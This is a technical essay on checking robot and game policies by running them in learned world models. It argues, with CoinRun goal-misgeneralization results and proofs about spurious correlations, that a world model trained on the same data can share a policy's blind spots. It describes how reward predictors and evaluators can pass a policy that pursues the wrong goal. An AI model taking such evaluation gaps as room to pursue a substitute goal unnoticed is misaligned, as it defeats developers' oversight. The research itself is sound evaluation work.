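# Correlated blind spots between a policy and a world model trained on the same data

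## Looking for a policy's faults in imagined rollouts

A policy is a trained system that chooses actions from observations, such as the software that moves a robot's arms in response to camera images. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation, and often the reward or outcome, from past observations and an action. Researchers have mostly used world models for planning and for training policies, which can practise inside the model instead of in the real environment. Developers now also test a finished policy by running it inside a world model and looking for mistakes before it controls anything real. If they find none, the policy may be sound, or the world model may have a blind spot (a class of situations that it predicts or scores wrongly, or never generates) that overlaps with the policy's own.

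### CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple video game, is enough to explain the terms. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well a policy trained on some levels performs on levels outside its training set. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles lie between them, some of them moving, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates every level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

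A policy for CoinRun receives the picture on the screen and returns a move. It learns by reinforcement learning, playing many levels while the training algorithm makes the moves that led to reward more likely. A trajectory is the record of one play from start to end (picture, move, reward, next picture, and so on).

A world model of CoinRun learns from such records too, but it learns something else, namely what the screen will show after a given move. Once it can do this for one step, it can do it for many, because each predicted picture can serve as the input for the next prediction. If the policy chooses the moves along the way, the result is an imagined rollout, a trajectory in which the game itself never ran. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as

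$$s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+H},$$

where the policy supplies each action $a$, the world model supplies each next state $s$, and $H$ is the number of steps.

In *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024) first trained a world model of CoinRun on 88,000 episodes of random play. Random play seldom gets far beyond the start of a level, and the model overfitted to opening scenes. They then trained a policy, recorded 10,000 episodes of its play and continued training the world model on those, after which it predicted varied scenes better. This is a natural way to get data because a competent policy visits parts of the environment that random play seldom reaches.

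### The parts of a world model

Every imagined rollout needs a starting situation, so the first thing to examine is where these situations come from. The source is often outside the trained network. It may be a folder of recorded first frames, an image editor that alters them, or a generator that produces scenes from text descriptions. The search can reach a situation missing from this source only if the world model generates it later in a rollout.

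The encoder compresses an observation, together with what came before, into a short list of numbers or tokens called a latent state, $z_t$. In one early system that Zidan and colleagues describe, the encoder turned an image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Compression loses information, and a model trained only to reproduce images can keep visual detail that is irrelevant to the task while losing a feature that matters. The decoder turns a latent state back into an image. Some world models have no decoder, such as MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in Go and chess. But a policy that takes camera images as input needs a decoder to act inside the model, and so does a person who wants to watch.

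Given the latent state and an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. In CoinRun, it has to predict both whether a jump clears the gap and what the next stretch of the level looks like as it scrolls into view.

The last part, the reward or outcome predictor, turns a latent state into a score, $\hat r_t \sim p_\psi(r_t \mid z_t)$. In CoinRun, it would estimate whether the character has just collected the coin. Many video-based world models lack this part. Kazemi and colleagues' model, for example, generates images but doesn't score them, so the scoring has to be done separately.

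*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model and rates its plans with a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### A policy that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of a competent policy with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In every training level the coin was at the far right, as in the original game, and next to a wall. They then tested the policy with the coin at a random reachable spot. The policy still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

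The coin apparently kept some influence on the trained policy's behaviour, though far too little to make the policy collect it reliably. A policy that cannot see the coin will still bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such a policy would miss it. The trained policy missed it less often.

"Go to the wall" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well as descriptions of what the policy had learned, so the researchers tested it on levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that the policy had learned to go right. The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the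 coin made no discernible difference. Its estimate was highest for the spot just before the wall, which the policy ran past. So both networks, trained on the same play, largely ignored the coin but learned different substitutes for it.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization: a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the character gets stuck or dies. Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. In the first, an agent pursuing some reward function produces $\tau$ with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. In the second, a "device", meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal, produces it with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment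 is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The test worked in a small grid world, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a trajectory heading for the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a trajectory from a policy that had memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable beyond small examples, so people judge by watching how the policy behaves.

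*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Two of its examples show failures that occurred even though the training signal was correct. In the first, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was shown ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables that it had to ask the user about. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was. In the second, a policy had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It kept following when the partner took a wrong order, and collected repeated penalties that left it with a lower score than if it had stood still.

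Ordinary tests are poor at catching this. The CoinRun policy does exactly what its developer wants on levels built like the training levels, so a tester has to move the coin to expose the fault.

### The check, step by step

Suppose a developer has a policy and a world model, and wants to know whether the policy has learned a goal like "go right".

The first step is to choose starting situations, which can be real ones. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) started their rollouts from the first camera frames of episodes in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies on real robots. To find wrong goals, it is more promising to change something that was constant in training. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They used an image-editing model to add an unfamiliar object (a soft toy or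 a coloured cloth) to the overhead view of a familiar scene, then used a second model to fill in the matching views from the robot's other cameras. The equivalent in CoinRun is a picture of a level with the coin halfway along.

The next step is to run the policy inside the world model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives an algorithm that encodes the first observation, then repeatedly samples an action from the policy and a next state from the dynamics, decoding the states into observations. If the policy takes images as input, it receives each decoded image before it acts again. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this closed-loop evaluation in *WorldFailBench*. The feedback makes the policy's later actions depend on what the model showed it earlier, an effect that replaying recorded actions would not reveal. It also causes errors to accumulate. Jeon and colleagues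 ran their rollouts for thirty seconds, while Choromanski and colleagues kept theirs to eight seconds and name consistent generation over a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

If the world model has a reward predictor, the predictor can score the imagined rollout with almost no extra computation. Alternatively, a person or another model can watch the video and score it. Human scoring predates good video models. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), people labelled synthetic trajectories from a learned generative model, in that case to teach a reward model what they wanted. Choromanski and colleagues had people mark each video as success or failure. Jeon and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, which takes images as well as text, to score each video from 0 to 5. They chose a scale because a success-or-failure mark can count the world model's mistakes against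 the policy. For example, if the object vanishes from the gripper halfway through, the policy will fail to deliver it. GPT-4o therefore checks the wrist camera's view for glitches and gives credit for progress made before the glitch.

After scoring the policy, the last step is to look at how it failed. In CoinRun, the rollout that reveals the fault is one where the character jumps well, stays alive and goes past the coin. Choromanski and colleagues found a similar failure in a robot policy. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which was familiar from training. When they watched the videos, they found that a significant portion of the failures with unfamiliar objects were of this type. From the success rate alone, a developer might have concluded that new objects are hard to handle and tried to improve the grasping.

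Serious failures can be rare, so plain sampling may need many rollouts to find one. *StressDream* (2026) instead steers a video world model towards failure events that the tester describes in words, which means the tester has to think of the event first.

### Why developers use a learned substitute

Testing a policy on physical robots ties them up and requires people to supervise and reset the scene. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) adds that a generalist robot policy should work across a combinatorial number of environments, too many to set up by hand. Conventional simulators don't need physical robots, but someone has to build every scene and object, and soft objects and people are hard to simulate well.

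Some trials are also dangerous. To learn whether a robot will grab at a block next to a human hand, a tester has to put a hand there. Choromanski and colleagues ran this scene in their world model instead, and the gripper touched the hand. In another simulated scene, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. They then rebuilt the scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is about the strongest evidence the method can offer, because the model predicted faults that turned out to be real, but it doesn't show how many faults the model failed to predict.

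Their broader comparison covers more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. On familiar scenes, the world model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the strongest version, they also compared the effects of different scene changes and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, though over only a handful of conditions. Jeon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, based on 4,186 rollouts of eight policies, which took the equivalent of about 100 hours on a single high-end processor. Their model also reproduced one policy's tendency to choose the wrong object. These figures are impressive for a developer choosing between policies, but a correlation between success rates is a weaker guide to whether a particular fault would have shown up, because a model can rank eight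 policies correctly and still miss the same failure in all of them.

Work on cars is further along than work on robots, at least in scale. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, has adapted Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3 to expose its driving system to simulated tornadoes, wrong-way trucks and elephants. The announcement gives no figures on how well behaviour in these scenes matches behaviour on the road. Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry are trained from scratch on only the road data their developer collected. Waymo's model was instead pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, and the two robot world models above also build on pretrained video models.

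Many developers will not have that option or will not take it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that by 2026 a single learned model could even be used both to train a policy and to audit the result. If a developer trains the world model on the policy's own training data, both systems learn the task from the same evidence, and the trajectories that misled the policy also shape the world model used to check it.

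## Working out what the shared data leaves undecided

The worry about shared training data is that the world model will miss what the policy gets wrong because it learned from the same evidence. The full argument for CoinRun has more steps.

1. The training trajectories fit more than one account of the task. On every training level, touching the coin and reaching the end happen together.
2. The policy has learned a wrong account, such as "go right".
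3. The world model learned from the same trajectories, so its data favours the right account no more than the policy's data did.
4. Therefore the world model goes wrong in the same situations as the policy.
5. Therefore the policy's fault does not appear in imagined rollouts, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

For CoinRun, the first three steps of this inheritance argument seem sound, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. When the evidence supports two accounts equally, two learners can still settle on different ones, and a policy and a world model are very different learners. The argument must also assume either that the two systems break ties in the same way, or that the policy's mistakes lead it into situations that the world model's data doesn't cover. The assumption about coverage is usually easier to defend, because a policy that makes a mistake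 is often doing something that never happened in the data.

### Ties that more of the same data cannot break

Suppose that two hypotheses, $f$ and $g$, make the same prediction on every example in a training set $D$. Any training loss that depends only on those predictions is then the same for both:

$$f(x) = g(x)\ \text{for all } x \in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_D(f) = L_D(g).$$

More examples don't help if $f$ and $g$ agree on those too, which is why 100,000 training levels didn't separate "get the coin" from "go right". The learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias is whatever makes one hypothesis easier to reach than another, such as the learner's architecture or training algorithm.

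Langosco and colleagues isolated such a bias by training a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then testing it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Nothing in the training data favours colour over shape, yet the policy went for the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner during training, and the policy learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the data favoured the cheese over the corner, but the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so a bias can outweigh some contrary evidence.

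In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment, they found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the policy to handle coins placed anywhere.

The same kind of tie occurs in world models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on the pedals and not on the windscreen wiper. In recordings from rainy days, wiper use and deceleration occur together, so a world model trained on them predicts that the car will slow down whenever the wiper comes on. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the two features occur together in the training data but may not occur together elsewhere.

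For a linear model the tie is easy to write down. Let the true deceleration be $y = \beta x_1$, where $x_1$ is braking, and suppose that the wiper setting in the training data is always $x_2 = \gamma x_1$. Then, for any number $\lambda$,

$$(\beta - \lambda\gamma)\,x_1 + \lambda x_2 = \beta x_1$$

throughout the training data. Infinitely many models fit perfectly, and all but the one with $\lambda = 0$ respond to the wiper. A common way to choose among them is to penalize large weights. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the sum of squared weights, $(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2$, is smallest at $\lambda = 1/2$, so the resulting model expects the wiper alone to have half the effect of braking. Real correlations are seldom exact, but Zhu and colleagues show that under such a penalty the model leans on the wiper more heavily as the correlation gets tighter.

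They also point out that a model with the wrong causal structure can have no prediction error. Someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crowing is right every morning, but would be wrong to expect that making the rooster crow would bring up the sun. Low error on recorded trajectories is therefore poor evidence that the world model will predict accurately once a policy starts doing something new.

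### A predictor that ignores the action

To expose a faulty policy, a world model has to predict the result of an action that the training data may never show in that situation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that the training data may constrain this prediction very little.

Take $n$ records, each with a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor $f(x,a)$ outputs a number that the logistic function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into a probability of success. The training loss is the average over all records of

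$$\ell(f,y) = -y\log\sigma(f) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(f)\bigr).$$

Proposition 1 assumes that each context shows only one action, so that $a_i = \pi(x_i)$ for some function $\pi$. Then for every predictor $f(x,a)$ there is a predictor $h(x)$ that ignores the action and has exactly the same training loss. For the proof, define $h(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$. On every record

$$h(x_i) = f(x_i,\pi(x_i)) = f(x_i,a_i),$$

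so the two make the same predictions and incur the same loss. This is another tie, with "the action matters" and "the action makes no difference" as the competing hypotheses.

Xu and colleagues caution that their result shows that a fit can ignore actions, not that a trained network will. A network shares its parameters across contexts, so what it learns about jumping on one level can carry over to another. The result also concerns this simplified loss, not the losses developers use for world models in practice.

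Another reason not to read too much into it is that the assumption holds almost trivially for camera images, because exactly the same image seldom occurs twice. The practical question is whether *similar* contexts come with different actions.

Their second proposition covers data that contains such contrasts. Suppose that $m$ pairs of records share a context, with one action leading to success and the other to failure. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability. The best choice is one half, which gives a loss of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, per pair, so the pairs add at least $(2m/n)\log 2$ to the average loss. If a predictor uses the action and its outputs for the two actions differ by 10, the loss on a pair can fall to about 0.013. Xu and colleagues use this result to motivate CureWM, a method for repairing world models by adding such contrasts to their training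 data.

Do trained networks drift towards ignoring the action? Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe what the drift would look like for a model that predicts observations. If a policy $\pi$ collected the data, the usual next step from a state $s$ is an average over the actions that $\pi$ takes there. With a finite set of actions, it is

$$\bar T(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s, a),$$

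where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. A world model can come close to fitting the data by learning $\bar T$ in place of $T$. An imagined rollout then shows where the old behaviour would have led, whatever the policy under test actually does.

Measurements by Nam and colleagues suggest a partial drift. They held a training state fixed, swapped in other actions and recorded how far the model's prediction moved. In all four environments, it moved less where the experts who generated the data had strongly favoured one kind of action. In Push-T, where the task is to push a block to a target, the expert tends to head towards the block when far from it, and the model responded less to the action in those states. A model trained on Push-T also did badly on a variant where the task is to steer around the block. They note that low sensitivity doesn't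 by itself make a prediction wrong.

In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of training data. They retrained only the dynamics part of an existing world model for two simulated robot tasks, each time on 100,000 interactions. One version learned from an expert's rollouts, another from the same kind of rollouts with random noise added to the actions. They then changed an action slightly and measured the relative error of the predicted effect, $\hat\Delta$, against the true effect, $\Delta$, as $\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert/\lVert\Delta\rVert$.

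The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the version trained with noise was more accurate at predicting the effect of a changed action, by about 16% when pushing a cube and about 48% when inserting a peg. A version trained on movements spread evenly over the workspace did worst on both measures, so varied data alone was not enough. The result covers only two tasks, but it fits the theory, and the usual measure of prediction error would not have shown the difference between the first two versions.

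### The coin in each part of the world model

Suppose the developer of the CoinRun policy that runs past the coin trained a world model on the trajectories from that policy's training. The policy played badly early in training, so the data contains many deaths, and the world model can learn a lot about enemies and obstacles from them. But the data never shows the character past the coin, because the coin always stood against the end wall and touching it ended the level. The data therefore covers failures of skill much better than failures of goal.

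The search can fail because of where it starts. Imagined trajectories commonly start from recorded states, as *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) notes, and in those states the coin only ever appears at the end of the level. The world model generates the rest of the level as it scrolls into view, but if it fits its data well, it will place the coin beside the end wall there too. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* instead starts from random latent states, which may give more varied scenes, but whether any of them contains a misplaced coin is left to chance.

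When the tester edits a frame to put the coin halfway along the level, the encoder and decoder have to preserve the change. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a failure in which the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one. In its example, a new maze comes out with the character and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. This happens before the model predicts any steps. In CoinRun, the coin would similarly vanish or move back to the end of the level. Since the policy acts on the decoded image, it would then face an ordinary level and pass the test.

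CoinRun provides some evidence that world models can omit objects when they reconstruct a level. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), several world models trained on 500 levels and then reconstructed harder ones. The baseline models left out newly appearing enemies, while the paper's own method captured them. Coins may be reconstructed more reliably than those enemies because they already appear in the training levels.

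If the coin is still there, the dynamics model has to show the character running past it. The coin should stay where it is and scroll off the screen. But in the training data, a character that gets this close to a coin usually collects it, so the model may show the character collecting this one instead.

It may also draw another coin at the end wall, where the training data always had one. *MineDreamer* (2024) reports something similar for a system that generates an image of the result of following an instruction in Minecraft. When its training images all showed the moment of completion, the system drew completed goals into scenes where they made no sense. For example, if it was told to chop a tree while facing the sky, it could draw a broken log in the sky.

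On the training levels, "coin touched" and "end reached" predict the reward equally well, so a developer can't determine from the training loss which one the reward predictor has learned. The closest evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues' experiment, where the critic's estimates depended on the end of the level and hardly at all on the coin. The two are only loosely comparable, because a critic estimates future reward and a reward predictor estimates immediate reward.

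For each of these possibilities, the table shows the faulty policy's result for a person watching the video and for each kind of reward predictor.

| What happens in the world model | Person watching | Predictor that learned "coin touched" | Predictor that learned "end reached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every start has the coin at the end | Success | Success | Success |
| The tester moves the coin, but the encoder and decoder put it back at the end | Success, unless the person compares the first decoded frame with the edited picture | Success | Success |
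| The coin stays in place, but the model wrongly shows the character collecting it | Success | Success | Failure, for the wrong reason |
| The character runs past the coin, and the model draws a second coin at the end | Fault visible, along with an obvious glitch | Success | Success |
| The character runs past the coin and reaches the end without it | Fault visible | Failure, correctly | Success |

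A predictor that learned "end reached" always misses the fault, even when the images are perfect. A person looking at the images can spot it, but only if the encoder preserves the coin and the dynamics model doesn't make the character collect it. Comparing the first decoded frame with the edited picture takes almost no effort and shows whether the encoder has redrawn the starting scene.

Even with a perfect simulation, chance can hide the fault in a small sample. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on this failure, tested a policy of the same type on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The policy still collected the coin in 59% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that the difference may come only from better survival. At a 59% success rate, five rollouts on random levels would all succeed about 7% of the time. Watching where the character goes after it misses a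 coin reveals more than counting the coins it collects.

### Different errors from the same data

The inheritance argument works only if the world model goes wrong where the policy does. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy and a critic on the same gameplay, and the two still generalized differently, which is a counterexample to any simple version of the argument. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the end wall, but the policy ran straight through the wall whenever it could. The researchers attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the two networks.

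Suppose a tester used this critic to score the policy. Both networks wrongly treat the coin as irrelevant, so on levels with a moved coin and a solid wall, the policy finishes at the wall, the critic's estimate there is high, and the tester misses the fault. On levels with a passable wall, the estimate drops as the policy keeps running, which gives the tester a reason to look closer. The difference between the networks helps only if the tester includes a situation that reveals it.

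In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, the argument fails at an earlier step. The policy moves through a maze collecting keys and opening chests. It earns a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

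A reward predictor trained on the same trajectories should not share this fault. The policy picked up many keys for no immediate reward, so the data shows that keys are not rewarded in themselves. The policy probably overvalued keys because they used to lead to rewards later, whereas the predictor only has to match the reward at each step. Nobody appears to have tried this check with a world model, but it suggests a test for any suspected fault, which is whether the wrong account of what is rewarded makes a false prediction anywhere in the recorded trajectories. It does for the keys, but not for the coin at the end of the level.

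Architecture also affects how faithfully a world model reproduces its environment. *Jasmine* (2025), a codebase for training world models, reproduces the CoinRun study from the 2024 paper on Genie, a system that learns playable environments from video. When the developers strictly followed the published design, the generated images deteriorated over the rollout. To reproduce the game faithfully, they had to feed in the actions as separate inputs instead of adding them to the representation of the video.

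### Correlations that come from behaviour

In CoinRun, the researchers built the misleading correlation into the levels, but such correlations often come from whoever produced the trajectories. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy demonstrations, and it can learn to rely on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but wasn't the reason for it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this problem causal confusion in a 2019 paper, and Xu and colleagues relate their own argument to it.

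*InSpire* (2025) gives a compact definition. Let $u$ be the factors that matter for the task, $v$ those that don't, and $a$ the expert's action. The expert looks only at $u$, so in principle $a$ is independent of $v$. But if $u$ and $v$ happen to be correlated in the demonstrations, then typically

$$p_{\text{train}}(a,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(a)\,p_{\text{train}}(v),$$

and a policy can predict the expert's action from $v$.

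In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each way of pulling occurred more often with a certain background colour. The trained policy succeeded only 44% of the time, because a white background often made it pull horizontally even with a book on top, which caused a fall. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%.

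We could check the original policy in a world model trained on the same demonstrations. The world model doesn't have to choose a pull, so the background need not mislead it. But if the demonstrators always chose correctly, its data contains no horizontal pull with a book on top and no falling book. It may therefore predict that the target book will slide out neatly, as in every horizontal pull in the data. Both systems then fail on the same case, even though they didn't learn the same mistake. This is the stronger version of the inheritance argument, because a policy that departs from good demonstrations has, almost by definition, left the support of the data, which is the set of situations and actions the data contains.

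In reinforcement learning there is no demonstrator, and the policy can create the spurious correlation itself. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes it from confounding in imitation learning because in policy confounding the agent contributes to the correlation.

Suau and colleagues' main example is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then has to cross the maze and choose the goal of the same colour. It receives +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. Once the policy has settled on one path for green and another for purple, the agent's location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path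 to the other, the trained policies could no longer find the right goal.

Nothing about the maze makes location a sign of the colour. The policy's own habit does. Suau and colleagues define the effect by comparing two predictions. In one, the prediction uses only states that the policy actually visits. In the other, an outside intervention, written $\text{do}(\cdot)$, puts the agent in a location regardless of how the policy would have got there. Under the trained policy $\pi$,

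$$R^{\pi}(\text{at green goal}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\text{at green goal})) = \pm 1,$$

because after the intervention the signal could have been either colour. A reward predictor trained on this policy's trajectories faces the same shortcut, since "at the green goal" fits every reward on record there. If a tester then slides the policy on to the wrong path in the world model, the predictor may score the wrong goal as a success.

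Full observation does not prevent the problem. In another grid, called Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at all times. Once it always takes the top row, it can ignore which row it is in, and it then makes mistakes when a diversion sign forces it down to the bottom row.

The timing matters when assembling training data. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's play, at first improved on both the original and the altered mazes, then got worse on the altered ones as it settled on a single route. DQN, which also learns from a store of earlier play, did well with a store of 100,000 experiences, but in the Frozen T-Maze it declined when the store held only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented its decline in that maze, but random noise was not enough in an environment where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door.

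A world model trained on "the same trajectories" as a policy could therefore be trained on either the policy's whole training history or recordings of the finished policy. The history includes early exploration, which contains the evidence against the shortcut, whereas in the recordings the correlation is at full strength. Suau and colleagues used toy environments and leave open how common the effect is in realistic ones.

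*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies the idea to world models with a constructed example. One action takes an agent towards a region where it can then collect a reward of 1 at every step. Another, which the data-gathering policy almost never chooses, leads to a region where all rewards are negative. Because the data barely covers this bad region, the world model can be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its training loss. It assigns a reward of 20 to part of the region. A policy optimized in the model therefore goes there, and a policy that already went there would get an excellent score in the model.

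They also give an example where the encoder is at fault. The agent moves to state $s_2$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to $s_3$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and the encoder gives both states the same latent code. The usual action works about equally well in both. An alternative action earns +2 in $s_2$ but $-2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the data-gathering policy tries the alternative once in 10,000 visits. Then only one episode in a million contains the penalty of −200, and the merged code looks harmless. A policy that always takes the alternative earns, on average,

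$$0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times (-200) = -0.02.$$

A world model that shares this encoder represents the two states identically, so searching with it cannot reveal that the action is fine in one and disastrous in the other.

### Why the world model may keep coin and wall apart

The best objection to this argument is that predicting observations demands much more than earning a reward. A CoinRun policy can ignore the coin and still earn full reward in training, but a world model that ignores it mispredicts the end of every level, which raises its loss. Langosco and colleagues suggest that policies learn substitute goals partly because these can give more frequent feedback than the real goal. A model that has to predict every pixel already gets feedback on everything in the frame, so it should learn to represent coins and walls separately, even if the policy never did.

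This is probably right about many images, but the model only has to keep what it needs to redraw the frames in its training data. If every coin stands beside an end wall, a single latent feature for "end of the level" could be enough to draw both. A smaller code makes this merging more likely, so the risk is greater with the 32 numbers per frame in one early system than with the 4,096 in Hansen and Wang's model. However, Hansen and Wang train their encoder by hiding up to 90% of a frame and scoring the reconstruction of the hidden parts, which rewards filling in a hidden coin when the wall is visible.

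Nam and colleagues work out a condition under which a world model can cope with new combinations of familiar things. Suppose that each feature $k$ of the next state depends on only a few features of the current state and action, and let $\mathcal{U}_k$ be the set of values that those few take. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of complete combinations. Then it can happen that

$$\mathcal{C}^{\text{test}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{C}^{\text{train}} \quad\text{while}\quad \mathcal{U}_k^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_k^{\text{train}}\ \text{for every } k.$$

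The situation as a whole is new, but everything relevant to each prediction is familiar. For instance, a coin disappears when the character touches it, regardless of where the level ends. A model that has learned this rule can apply it to a coin anywhere. But levels with the coin at the end fit "the coin disappears when the character reaches the wall" just as well, so a model trained only on those levels may learn the wrong rule.

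Their experiments tested world models on eight tasks that combine familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. When the models received the true state instead of images, planning held up or improved on tasks that involve only free movement. It got worse on every task that requires precise contact with objects, and prediction errors there often grew tenfold to a thousandfold. Running past a coin is more like free movement than contact, which favours the objection. But performance dropped more for models that had to work from images, as a CoinRun world model does.

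None of this helps the reward predictor, which has only a single number to match. A world model that predicts images of the coin and the wall perfectly can still reward a rollout for reaching the wall rather than the coin. If the objection is right, a developer should trust the model's predicted images more than its predicted rewards.

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training a world model only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end and then moving the coin. Existing work on CoinRun world models has other aims. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compares models trained on random play with models trained on a competent agent's play, and *Jasmine* is mainly about speed and faithful images.

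The experiment would take fairly little time and effort. Langosco and colleagues have published their modified levels, and *Jasmine* reproduces the CoinRun study about ten times faster than earlier code. A researcher could train the world model on the policy's own training trajectories, edit the coin into the middle of a first frame, and check whether the coin survives decoding and scrolls away as the character passes. A reward predictor trained alongside the world model would show what score the policy gets at the wall. The experiment would need more than one run because the data leaves the answer open, so the result might change with the architecture or even the random starting weights.

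## Testing whether the world model shows failures

A developer can look for blind spots directly by giving the world model situations whose real outcome is known. In CoinRun, the developer could save the game just before a coin halfway along a level, then play two sequences of moves from that point, one that runs into the coin and one that jumps over it. The world model gets the same starting frame and the same moves. If both imagined rollouts show the character collecting the coin, the model has a blind spot that would hide the fault of a policy that runs past coins.

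The start stays fixed so that a world model that ignores actions can't get both halves of the pair right. CureWM adds these same contrasts to training data. The tester can also keep the moves and change the scene, for instance by shifting the coin, which tests the encoder too. Changing both at once makes a wrong prediction harder to trace.

Someone then has to run the changed situation in the game, in a conventional simulator or on a robot. With robots, this step is needed even when the result seems obvious, because a robot with a weakened grip may still hold on to the object. Outcomes also vary from run to run, so repeating these runs shows how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect world model.

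The scorer needs its own test. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to decide whether an imagined rollout succeeded. The classifier was right on 93.6% of 500 videos from a conventional simulator, but it labelled 24 of the 224 failures as successes. With this classifier, even a perfect world model would seem to turn about 11% of failures into successes.

The actions can come from a recording or from the policy itself, acting in closed loop. Recorded actions make the comparison cleaner because they are identical in both worlds, but closed-loop rollouts are closer to the check a developer runs.

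### Optimism, gap and AUROC

Let $q_i$ be the world model's predicted chance that action sequence $i$ succeeds. For a model that only generates video, $q_i$ can be the share of repeated rollouts that a scorer marks as successes. Let $S$ be the set of sequences that succeed in reality and $F$ the set that fail. Then

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} q_i, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} q_i.$$

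Optimism is the average predicted chance of success for actions that fail, so it should be close to 0. The gap is the difference in predicted value between succeeding and failing actions, and it should be close to 1.

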